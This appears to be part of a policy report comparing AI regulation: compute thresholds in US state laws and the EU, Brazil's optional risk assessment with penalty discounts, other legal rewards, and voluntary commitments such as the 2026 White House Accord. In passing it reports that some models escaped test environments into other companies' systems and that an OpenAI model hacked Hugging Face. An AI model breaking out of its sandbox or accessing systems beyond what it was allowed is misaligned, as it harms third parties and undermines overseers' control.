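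If Calder had used 1.2×10²⁶ operations, both states would have required the framework, the report with its summaries of risk assessments, and the regular summaries on internal use. With the same model but revenue of $400 million, Calder would only have had to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. But the fines in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so neither state could have fined Calder for ignoring these duties.

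The choice between a threshold of 10²⁵ and one of 10²⁶ therefore determines whether Calder must examine its model for weapons-related abilities before release. The choice would matter little if every dangerous model were above the higher threshold.

### Whether computation is the right test

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He warned that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation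 for this reason.

This is a serious problem for the American laws. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning does not solve it, because Anthropic's figures already include that compute, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. However, Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

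If Nesov is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, but only for its frontier models. The laws would not require a transparency report for a Claude model below the line, however capable it was. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models. But it protects a frontier developer's employee who works on these risks and reports a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever its size.

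Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures. It also already assesses its models, so a new duty would be less of a burden for it than for a company starting from nothing.

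The investor David Sacks opposes the lower threshold. In October 2026 he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

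McCandlish and Sacks can both be right, because a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and the law starts to cover unremarkable models. Better software also lets developers reach the same ability with less computation, as the research group Epoch AI explains, so remarkable models fall below the threshold. Nesov guessed that methods which became available in 2026 had the same effect as roughly tripling the computation. If that happened every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with about 3.3×10²⁵ operations next year and 1.1×10²⁵ the year after. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would then keep such models covered for only about two years.

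A revenue test would address much of Sacks's objection. A law that combined 10²⁵ operations with $500 million in revenue would cover Calder and leave out almost every startup. It would also leave out a startup with a dangerous model, a gap that California's legislators admitted. No pair of thresholds can exempt every small company and cover every dangerous model, so the better choice depends on how much work the duty requires. Publishing a summary takes little work, so the threshold for it can be low. Legislators have more reason to worry about covering harmless models when the duty is months of testing.

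Another reply is to designate models by capability, as the Commission can do under Article 51. This addresses the danger directly and doesn't become outdated when software improves. But if a company must assess its model only when the model is dangerous, it has to test the model to find out whether the duty applies. A developer that would rather not know how dangerous its model is could also test it half-heartedly and report that it fell below the threshold.

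By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on computation does well on the first two criteria but badly on verification, because laboratories usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's figures until the company published them. Capability tests have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat them, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

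Developers are also discussing pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when software improves, so it reflects progress that a count of operations misses. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A legal threshold based on loss could therefore miss some of the abilities that matter most for cyberattacks.

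The EU's combination is better than any of these measures alone. The computation threshold triggers the duty early and gives companies a clear rule, and the Commission can add a capable model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. The weakness is that the Commission has to learn about a model before designating it, and the provider of a model below 10²⁵ operations has no duty to notify anyone.

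California and New York could close much of their own gap by attaching the duty to the developer. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to assess and report on every later model that matched or outperformed that one in the company's own tests. Developers already make such comparisons when they advertise new models, so a company that had advertised a model as its best yet would find it awkward to tell the state that the model was too weak to need an assessment.

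## The case for an optional assessment rewarded with lower penalties

A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 lets most companies decide whether to classify an AI system's risk before release. Companies that do so can ask for lower penalties if they later break the law.

The argument for an optional assessment is that companies sort themselves by risk, so the authority doesn't have to know in advance which ones are high-risk. An online shop whose software recommends shoes will almost certainly never face a fine for it, so a discount on fines is worth almost nothing to the shop and it skips the assessment. Norvale's ranking tool could unlawfully reject thousands of applicants, so Norvale has a reason to do the assessment.

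An optional assessment would also save regulators effort. Where the law requires a record for every system, an authority that enforces the law must pursue companies that never wrote one, even if their products hurt nobody. If the assessment is optional, officials can wait for a complaint or an accident before investigating, and the company then volunteers its assessment to get the lower penalty.

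The prospect of a smaller fine also slightly weakens one reason companies have for not putting doubts in writing, which is that written doubts can be used against them in court. If Norvale's staff note in March that the tool seems to mark down people who took time off to raise children, and the company releases the tool in April anyway, that note will be important evidence in any lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody had checked the tool.

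But sorting works only if companies already know roughly how risky their products are. A startup that thinks its ranking tool is ordinary office software will value the discount as little as the shoe shop does, although it has the most need to check. Making the assessment optional also saves only a little time if a harmless business could classify its software in minutes on a short form. It saves far more when the assessment takes months. Brazil made the quick assessment optional and kept the longer one, the algorithmic impact assessment, compulsory for high-risk systems.

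### From duty to good practice

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, drafted the committee's text and recommended which amendments to accept. In July 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed Amendment 135, to delete the preliminary assessment altogether. In September the committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, lists among the speakers representatives of an American technology trade association and of Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI).

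Gomes turned the assessment into a good practice "instead of a legal obligation" on 28 November, when he partly accepted Senator Mara Gabrilli's Amendment 146 in *Complementação de Voto*. In the same document, he rejected Amendment 135 because the assessment was important for categorising systems by risk.

The largest change to the assessment came in through Gabrilli's amendment, which, by Gomes's own summary, had asked for much less. It dealt mainly with health care, and its proposal on the preliminary assessment was a streamlined way of accepting analyses by foreign authorities. Gomes's decisions to keep the assessment in the bill and to make it optional are compatible, since the bill has to include an assessment before anyone can earn a reward for it. But he did not explain at the time why he thought the assessment too important to delete yet chose not to require it. A week later, he told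 the committee that he had relaxed the rules out of respect for economic freedom.

Gomes described the November draft as "more ex post and much less ex ante", meaning that authorities would do more of their work after a system was in use and less before. He applied the phrase mainly to the list of high-risk uses, which regulators would be able to adapt over time. He contrasted this with the European approach, which critics had called disproportionate and static. An optional assessment also fits the description. However, the bill still provided for checks before release, because it kept the impact assessment for high-risk systems.

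Zanatta and Rielli, of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, considered the November draft more conciliatory towards private interests than earlier drafts, but still urged the Senate to pass the bill. The committee approved it on 5 December. At that meeting, Gomes thanked the banking and industry federations for their support, and also thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede, according to the transcript (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The coalition's later campaign to restore the duty is therefore an attempt to fix one part of a bill it otherwise wanted.

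The full Senate adopted the text on 10 December, with four senators recording their opposition. It changed only some wording in Article 44.

### What Article 12 offers

Under Article 12, a company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before it puts a system on the market or uses it. Paragraph 1 describes this as a good practice that may bring the company benefits under Article 50, paragraph 1. Article 12 appears in the draft of 3 December, printed in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of that date, and later changes to the draft did not affect it.

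That part of Article 50 lists what authorities weigh when they choose a sanction, such as the gravity of the offence, the company's good faith and its policies on good practice. Fines can reach R$50 million or 2% of turnover, according to *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, a summary by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen.

Article 12 does not fix the size of the reduction. Suppose an authority would normally fine Norvale R$20 million because its tool discriminated. With an assessment on file, Norvale might pay R$12 million, R$19 million or the full R$20 million, and each result would be consistent with the word "may". Norvale therefore cannot estimate how much an assessment would save it. Regulators could solve this by publishing percentage reductions, as Brazil's data protection authority, which would coordinate AI supervision under the bill, already does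 for its own fines.

The article also sets no minimum quality for assessments. The Senate dropped the 2023 bill's penalties for deficient assessments, so a company that ticks "not high-risk" after five minutes has arguably carried out a preliminary assessment. Because the discount is discretionary, it is hard to value, but an authority can refuse it when an assessment is poor. A fixed discount would need a quality test.

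Paragraph 1 also offers a second reward, priority in conformity assessment procedures, which doesn't depend on the company breaking the law. If the wait were six months and priority cut it to two, Norvale could start selling four months earlier. Many companies would value that more than a discount on a fine they never expect to pay. But priority helps only companies that need a conformity assessment, and only if there is a queue.

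The assessment also has less obvious uses under other provisions. Under paragraph 5, a company may use the result to show that it meets the bill's requirements on safety, transparency and ethics. This is generous, since a classification assessment records a system's purpose but doesn't test the system. Under Article 16, a company that believes its system is not high-risk may send the sector regulator a reasoned petition with its assessment. For a borderline product, an official answer before launch could be more useful than any reduction in penalties.

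Norvale might want such an answer for its job-description tool. The Senate still lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but it added an exemption, absent in 2023, for systems that perform a restricted procedural task or do not influence the decision. The ranking tool would be very unlikely to qualify.

Under paragraph 6, a sector regulator may still require a company to carry out the assessment or hand over an existing one, so Norvale can skip the preliminary assessment only until a regulator asks for it. The coordinating authority may also reclassify a system, after hearing the company, and order an impact assessment. But the regulator must first learn that the ranking tool exists, and a company that has assessed nothing has no reason to draw attention to its system.

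Classifying a system can also create evidence against its developer. A high-risk system needs an impact assessment whether or not its developer has classified it, so Norvale gains no legal exemption by leaving its ranking tool unclassified. But if it classifies the tool as high-risk and then neglects the impact assessment, its own file proves that it knew the assessment was required. If it never classifies the tool, it can at least claim an honest mistake. The reward has to outweigh the value of that excuse as well as the cost of classifying the tool.

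### Optional in one article, required in another

On 2 December, three days before the committee's vote, Mecias de Jesus objected that the draft contradicted itself. Article 12 made the preliminary assessment optional, but Article 25 required the developer of a high-risk system to share it with the authorities, along with the compulsory impact assessment. He also pointed out in *Emenda* that Article 12 let sector regulators waive the assessment in certain cases, which makes no sense for something voluntary.

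The senator's Amendment 171 would have added the words "of a voluntary nature" to Article 12, deleted the power to grant waivers and limited the sharing requirement to the impact assessment. It would also have stated that the authority could order a preliminary assessment, so companies could not always have refused to do one.

The committee rejected the amendment on Gomes's recommendation. Gomes replied that he had already made the assessment rules considerably more flexible, which explains why he would not relax them further. But Mecias de Jesus had also asked for two articles to agree with each other, and none of the later changes Gomes listed resolved that conflict. It was still in the bill when the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

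A court could reconcile the articles in two ways. It might hold that a developer must share a preliminary assessment only if it has made one, in which case Norvale could send the impact assessment alone. Or it might hold that every developer of a high-risk system must have a preliminary assessment to share. The assessment would then be optional only for systems that are not high-risk, and a company cannot be sure its system is one of those without classifying it. A careful company would therefore have to assess every system and would gain little from the option.

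### The duty for general-purpose and generative systems

For Norvale's general-purpose model, the preliminary assessment remains compulsory. Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry one out, taking into account the uses they can reasonably expect and any potential systemic risk. If there is systemic risk, Article 30 also requires the developer, before release, to document its tests and the remaining risks, and to give companies that build on the system technical documentation they can understand.

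Several senators proposed amendments to limit the duties on general-purpose and generative systems to those in the high-risk category. Gomes rejected the amendments, arguing that the text already confined these duties to systems with systemic risk. But the bill defines systemic risk vaguely, as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights, and sets no threshold for computation or number of users. A small company's image generator could meet that definition if people widely used it to make fake nude pictures, while a very capable model with little effect on rights might not.

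The duty in Article 29 could also apply to the wrong product. The bill defines generative AI as a model intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. Norvale's first tool drafts job descriptions, so it may count as generative and need an assessment. The ranking tool may fall outside the definition because it only scores and sorts CVs. Norvale could then skip the assessment for the product that can keep people from getting a job. Regulators could avoid this by applying Article 29 only to the underlying model, but the model's assessment would not examine how the ranking tool treats applicants.

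The Senate also removed a stronger duty in Article 31, which until 5 December would have required developers of generative systems to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before selling their systems. Zanatta and Rielli quote the deleted text, which covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. Gomes said the deletion was needed to guarantee freedom of expression.

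The concern has some merit, because a developer that must reduce risks to "information integrity" may decide that blocking lawful political opinions is safest. But the objection doesn't apply to environmental damage, or to a model that produces demeaning pictures of disabled people, and Gomes could have deleted the contested items and kept the rest. Without Article 31, the developer of a generative system that is neither high-risk nor a source of systemic risk must classify the system, but has no specific duty to reduce the risks it notices while doing so. It has only a general obligation to ensure safety, and the bill leaves the details of that obligation to later regulation.

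### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote until the two houses reached an agreement (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still writing the Chamber's report on the bill (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, which can reject them.

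The bill remained before the Chamber after the elections of October 2026. Many unfinished bills lapse when a legislature ends, but the Chamber's rules exempt those that began in the Senate. If the outgoing deputies do not vote on the bill, their successors can take it up from February 2027. Article 12, the most prominent example of a penalty discount for assessing AI, could still change.

### Rewards in other laws

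Other legislators have offered different rewards, and some of them are easier for a company to value.

| | What the company must do | What it gains | Size of the gain | Promised or discretionary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Article 12 | Classify its system before release | A lighter sanction, priority in conformity assessment | Not fixed | Discretionary | Senate passed it in December 2024; Chamber postponed its vote in June 2026 |
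| EU: Article 101 | Make commitments under the Code of Practice | The Commission considers them when it sets a fine | Not fixed | Consideration promised, reduction discretionary | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: first-year leniency | Sign the Code | The AI Office assumes good faith if some commitments are unfinished | Small | Promised as a policy | Ended in August 2026 |
| Texas: AI governance act | Discover its own violation, for example through internal review while following the NIST framework | No liability under the act | Up to $200,000 for a single violation, more if it continues | Promised | In force since 1 January 2026 |
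| California: SB 813 | Have an approved private body certify its model | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | Potentially the whole claim | Promised | Proposed in 2025, not enacted that year |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Assess a high-impact product's effects on fundamental rights | Priority consideration from public buyers | Depends on sales to the state | Consideration promised, contract not | In force since 22 January 2026 |

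The European Union rewards companies for using the Code of Practice to meet a duty they already have. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models. When setting the fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

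A signatory can therefore insist that the Commission consider its commitments, but it can't insist on any particular reduction. If the Commission meant to fine Norvale €12 million and took off a quarter for the company's commitments, signing would save €3 million. The Commission could instead consider the commitments and leave the fine at €12 million. The article refers to commitments a company has made but doesn't mention whether it kept them, so a broken commitment might earn no credit or even count against Norvale. Companies can't estimate the reduction properly until the Commission has fined a signatory and explained how it set the amount.

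The AI Office's leniency towards signatories in the Code's first year gave them no extra protection from fines, because the Commission could not yet fine any provider under these rules. The more practical benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect this benefit every year, even if they never break the law.

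The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act offers a complete defence, which commentators often describe as a safe harbour for companies that follow the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US government's standards institute. Under the framework, a company identifies, measures and manages a system's risks and assigns responsibility for this work.

The defence lets a company escape liability if it discovers its own violation through means such as user feedback, adversarial testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that followed the framework perfectly but learned of the violation from the state's attorney general would not clearly qualify. The defence therefore rewards companies for looking for problems, which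 is closer to the purpose of an assessment than rewarding them for having a document.

A company's gain from doing the assessment is certain but small. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. After that, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day while a violation continues. For a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, a $200,000 penalty is 0.02% of that revenue.

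The defence also has little to protect companies from, because most of the act's prohibitions require intent. The act forbids a company to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove that intent. If Norvale's ranking tool marks down disabled applicants by accident, Norvale has probably not broken this law and doesn't need the defence. A company that meant to exclude them would already know, so it would be unlikely to discover the violation through adversarial testing. The defence gives no protection under federal employment law, where accidental discrimination could be unlawful.

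Colorado's original 2024 AI law combined a similar defence with much wider duties. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended discrimination. A company could defend itself if it found a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Norvale would have had good reason to want that defence, because an honest mistake could have put it in breach.

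SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, proposed a much larger reward. As introduced, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of the harm could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. SB 53, which California enacted that year, contains no such defence.

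A €3 million reduction in Norvale's fine costs the treasury money, whereas the reward under SB 813 could have cost the people harmed. If criminals had used Norvale's certified model to shut down a factory and the owner had lost $30 million, the owner might have recovered nothing from Norvale. The reward could have attracted far more developers than a small reduction in fines, but the injured party would have borne the cost of any mistake in the certificate. Developers would also have been the certifiers' customers, so certifiers might have been tempted to compete by being lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a lax certifier, but only after noticing the problem.

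South Korea's AI Basic Act rewards assessment through public procurement. A company that offers a product using high-impact AI, a category that includes recruitment and loan decisions, must make an effort to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand, but has no firm duty to complete the assessment. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed.

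Korea's arrangement is the reverse of Brazil's. A Korean provider must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Korea encourages and rewards the fuller study of effects on rights, but does not require it. This avoids the main weakness of Brazil's optional classification, because the company learns that its product is risky before deciding whether the reward is worth pursuing.

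Suppose two companies, Norvale and Calder, each offer a Korean ministry a tool for ranking applicants, and only Norvale has assessed its tool's effects on applicants' rights. The ministry must give Norvale's product priority consideration, but it may still buy Calder's if that is cheaper or works better. Norvale's advantage depends on how much weight officials give the assessment. Officials also need to read it, because a ministry that checks only whether a report exists will favour the company that can produce one fastest.

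Korea's preference in public tenders helps a company while it is trying to win customers, whereas a penalty discount helps only after something has gone wrong. A sales manager who would not plan for a fine three years away will take an interest in next month's tender. However, the preference does not help a company that sells only to private employers unless those employers start asking for the same assessment.

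## The case for voluntary commitments without legal duties

If private buyers asked for risk assessments, as Korean public bodies are supposed to, developers would have a commercial reason to do them, and legislators would not need to require or reward them. Supporters of voluntary commitments think the market already works roughly like this. Under their approach, each company would decide how and when to assess its models, publish its plans, and answer to customers, investors and critics if it did not follow them.

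President Donald Trump supports voluntary commitments without legal duties. He told reporters on 29 September 2026 that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The investor David Sacks, who opposes a lower computation threshold, wrote in spring 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

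### Why leave assessment to companies

Testing methods change faster than statutes. In 2023 a tester might have checked a chatbot for weapons risks by asking it questions about pathogens. By 2026 testers were giving models software tools and having them attack whole networks, and some models got out of the test environment and into other companies' systems. A law that prescribed the 2023 test would now make companies do work of little value. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

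Companies can agree on promises quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a state dinner, and six companies signed it about a week later, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. It already covered the break-ins that developers had disclosed that summer. The EU took eight months to adopt the AI Omnibus, which mainly postponed existing rules. But the Accord was quick partly because it is one page long and has no penalties. A statute can also leave the method open, as Article 55 of the AI Act does by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluation. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep lists of tests out of statutes, but a weak reason to have no legal duty at all.

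Another argument is that a legal minimum tends to become the maximum. Suppose Norvale runs twenty safety tests before each release, and a new law requires twelve of them. Before the law, nobody could have said which twelve were enough. Now, when a launch is running late, a manager can ask why the company is spending three weeks on eight tests that no regulator will look for. The legal department may agree to drop them, because a test the law doesn't require can still produce an embarrassing result.

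This could well happen under a law with a fixed checklist, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with the next argument, that customers, insurers and investors already reward care. If Norvale ran the eight extra tests because its customers wanted them, those customers would still want them after the law took effect. A legal minimum would also raise standards at any company that had been running only three tests.

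Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. A bank that puts Norvale's model into its customer service will ask how Norvale tested it, because the bank will have to deal with the complaints. An insurer might charge Norvale €2 million a year for liability cover, but €300,000 a year less if outside testers had examined the model. Investors also consider legal risk. Duball reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

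Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the general claim most strongly when he said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". OpenAI's conduct offers some support. The company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". However, OpenAI was already subject to legal duties in the EU and California, so its conduct can't be attributed to the market alone. According to Duball, the New York Times also reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face.

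The larger problem is that the market protects buyers better than anyone else. An employer who buys Norvale's ranking tool loses little when it wrongly rejects an applicant, and the applicant had no say in the purchase. The hack of Hugging Face did not depend on its being an OpenAI customer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that competition drives developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Insurance could correct this if developers had to pay for harm to outsiders, but insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and a model released last month has hardly any.

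### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would have both employees and outsiders test models before release for misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for wider harm to society. They also promised to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and to protect unreleased models against theft.

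The promises to test and report covered only models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model untested without breaking its promises. The companies also didn't specify who would audit them or hold them to account, as O'Brien and Miller noted at the time.

Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" (announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki), and the first seven companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

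At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered what a company does with a bad result. Each company promised to assess its most capable models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to define in advance the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and to explain how it would keep the risk below that level. If it could not keep the risk that low, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks containing these rules before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

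For Norvale, such a threshold might be a model's ability to help a novice shut down a hospital's network. If its filters kept failing to block requests for that help, Norvale would have to cancel the launch. This is close to what the EU's Code of Practice later required of signatories, and it has the same weakness of letting Norvale judge itself.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The six companies that signed the Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

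- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

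The companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the government's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that day how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

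A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor's opinion before releasing a model. If Norvale had signed the Accord, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model on 15 January, before the auditor had read any documents. The Accord therefore commits companies to less than Seoul did on the decision to release, but to more on outside scrutiny. Much depends on who the auditors are. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells audits of this kind, asked in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who would audit the AI auditors.

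A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The company's own directors conduct the first formal review of compliance. The task force can ask questions, but its purposes include preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

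Not all signatories think promises are enough, so a company's signature on the Accord is weak evidence that it opposes legal duties. The Accord leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Since June, Anthropic has proposed stricter legislation.

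### How a promise can acquire legal force

In California, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Elsewhere, a promise can still have legal consequences under much older laws.

Consumer protection law is the most direct way to enforce a voluntary commitment. US federal law forbids deceptive business practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If Norvale claims on its website that it tests every model for weapons risks before release, then releases one untested, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without proving that Norvale meant to deceive anyone. For a first deception, the agency usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. State attorneys general can bring cases under similar state laws.

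A precise statement about what a company does now is much easier to enforce than a vague one about its intentions. "We are committed to safety" is probably too general to mislead anyone. Signing the Accord is a promise about the future, and a company that later changed its mind could argue that it was sincere when it signed. But if it announced on 31 January that its minimum standards were in place when they were not, it would be making a false statement of fact. As with California's frameworks, vague wording is safer for the company, which undermines a system that depends on the public being able to tell when a company has broken its word.

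Enforcement also depends on the FTC's willingness to act. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force, so he should know what the companies promised. But he would be acting against partners in an agreement that his own government celebrates. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

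Contracts are more dependable for those who have them. A bank paying Norvale €2 million a year could insist on a clause requiring Norvale to follow its published safety framework for every new version. If Norvale skipped the framework's tests, the bank could claim damages and perhaps end the contract. However, suppliers often limit damages to about a year's fees, and if criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would normally have no rights under the bank's contract. The Accord itself is probably not a contract, because the companies received nothing definite in exchange for their promises.

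The hospital might instead sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, but common practice is only evidence of reasonable care and is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecasts on working radios. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though radios were not yet standard equipment, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

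This could affect companies that never promised anything. If all six signatories had outside auditors examine their controls and Calder did not, the hospital's lawyers could present that as evidence of carelessness. Calder could reply that a practice affordable for Google is unreasonable for a company of its size, or that an audit would not have prevented the attack. It might also argue that it had no duty to protect the hospital from criminals. If companies across the industry commonly did only a hurried week of testing, Calder's own hurried week would be easier to defend.

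### Withdrawal and newcomers

The most serious objection is that a company can abandon its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose waiting two months for tests would cost Norvale €40 million in business lost to Calder, while breaking its promise would cost €20 million in lost trust. Norvale would save €20 million by releasing early. If it also expected a €30 million fine, it would do better to wait.

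In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. This is more honest than quietly dropping a promise, but it means a careful developer can loosen its commitments in response to a careless rival.

Supporters reply that companies can solve the problem by promising together. If Norvale and Calder both wait two months, neither loses customers to the other. Huang said the developers were "moving together as one", and under the Accord they will meet regularly to agree on standards. This is a good answer, but only for the companies that take part. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord.

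Supporters of voluntary commitments can also point out that legal duties disappear too. Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But an executive order is unusually easy to revoke, while repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. The possibility of a future law might make companies keep their promises, but on the day of the signing Trump also said that the government would not support calls for "guardrails".

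Newcomers are a separate problem because they have promised nothing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, did not make the Seoul commitments. Supporters can answer that more companies may sign over time, as they did with the White House commitments, which grew from seven signatories in July 2023 to sixteen in July 2024. They can add that large customers will expect a newcomer to match its rivals' testing. Neither answer helps much with a company that gives its model away for anyone to download, since it has no customers to lose and cannot recall the copies if it signs later.

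## How a reduced penalty changes a company's decision to assess

A developer that has not promised to assess its systems may still do so if that saves it money. Penalty discounts rely on this incentive, and a short calculation shows when they can work.

### The calculation

Suppose Norvale is deciding whether to assess its ranking tool before launching it in Brazil. If it doesn't, it has a probability p₀ of being fined an amount F, so its expected cost is p₀ × F. An expected cost is an average over many companies in the same position. For example, a 2% chance of losing R$50 million has an expected cost of R$1 million, although each company loses either R$50 million or nothing.

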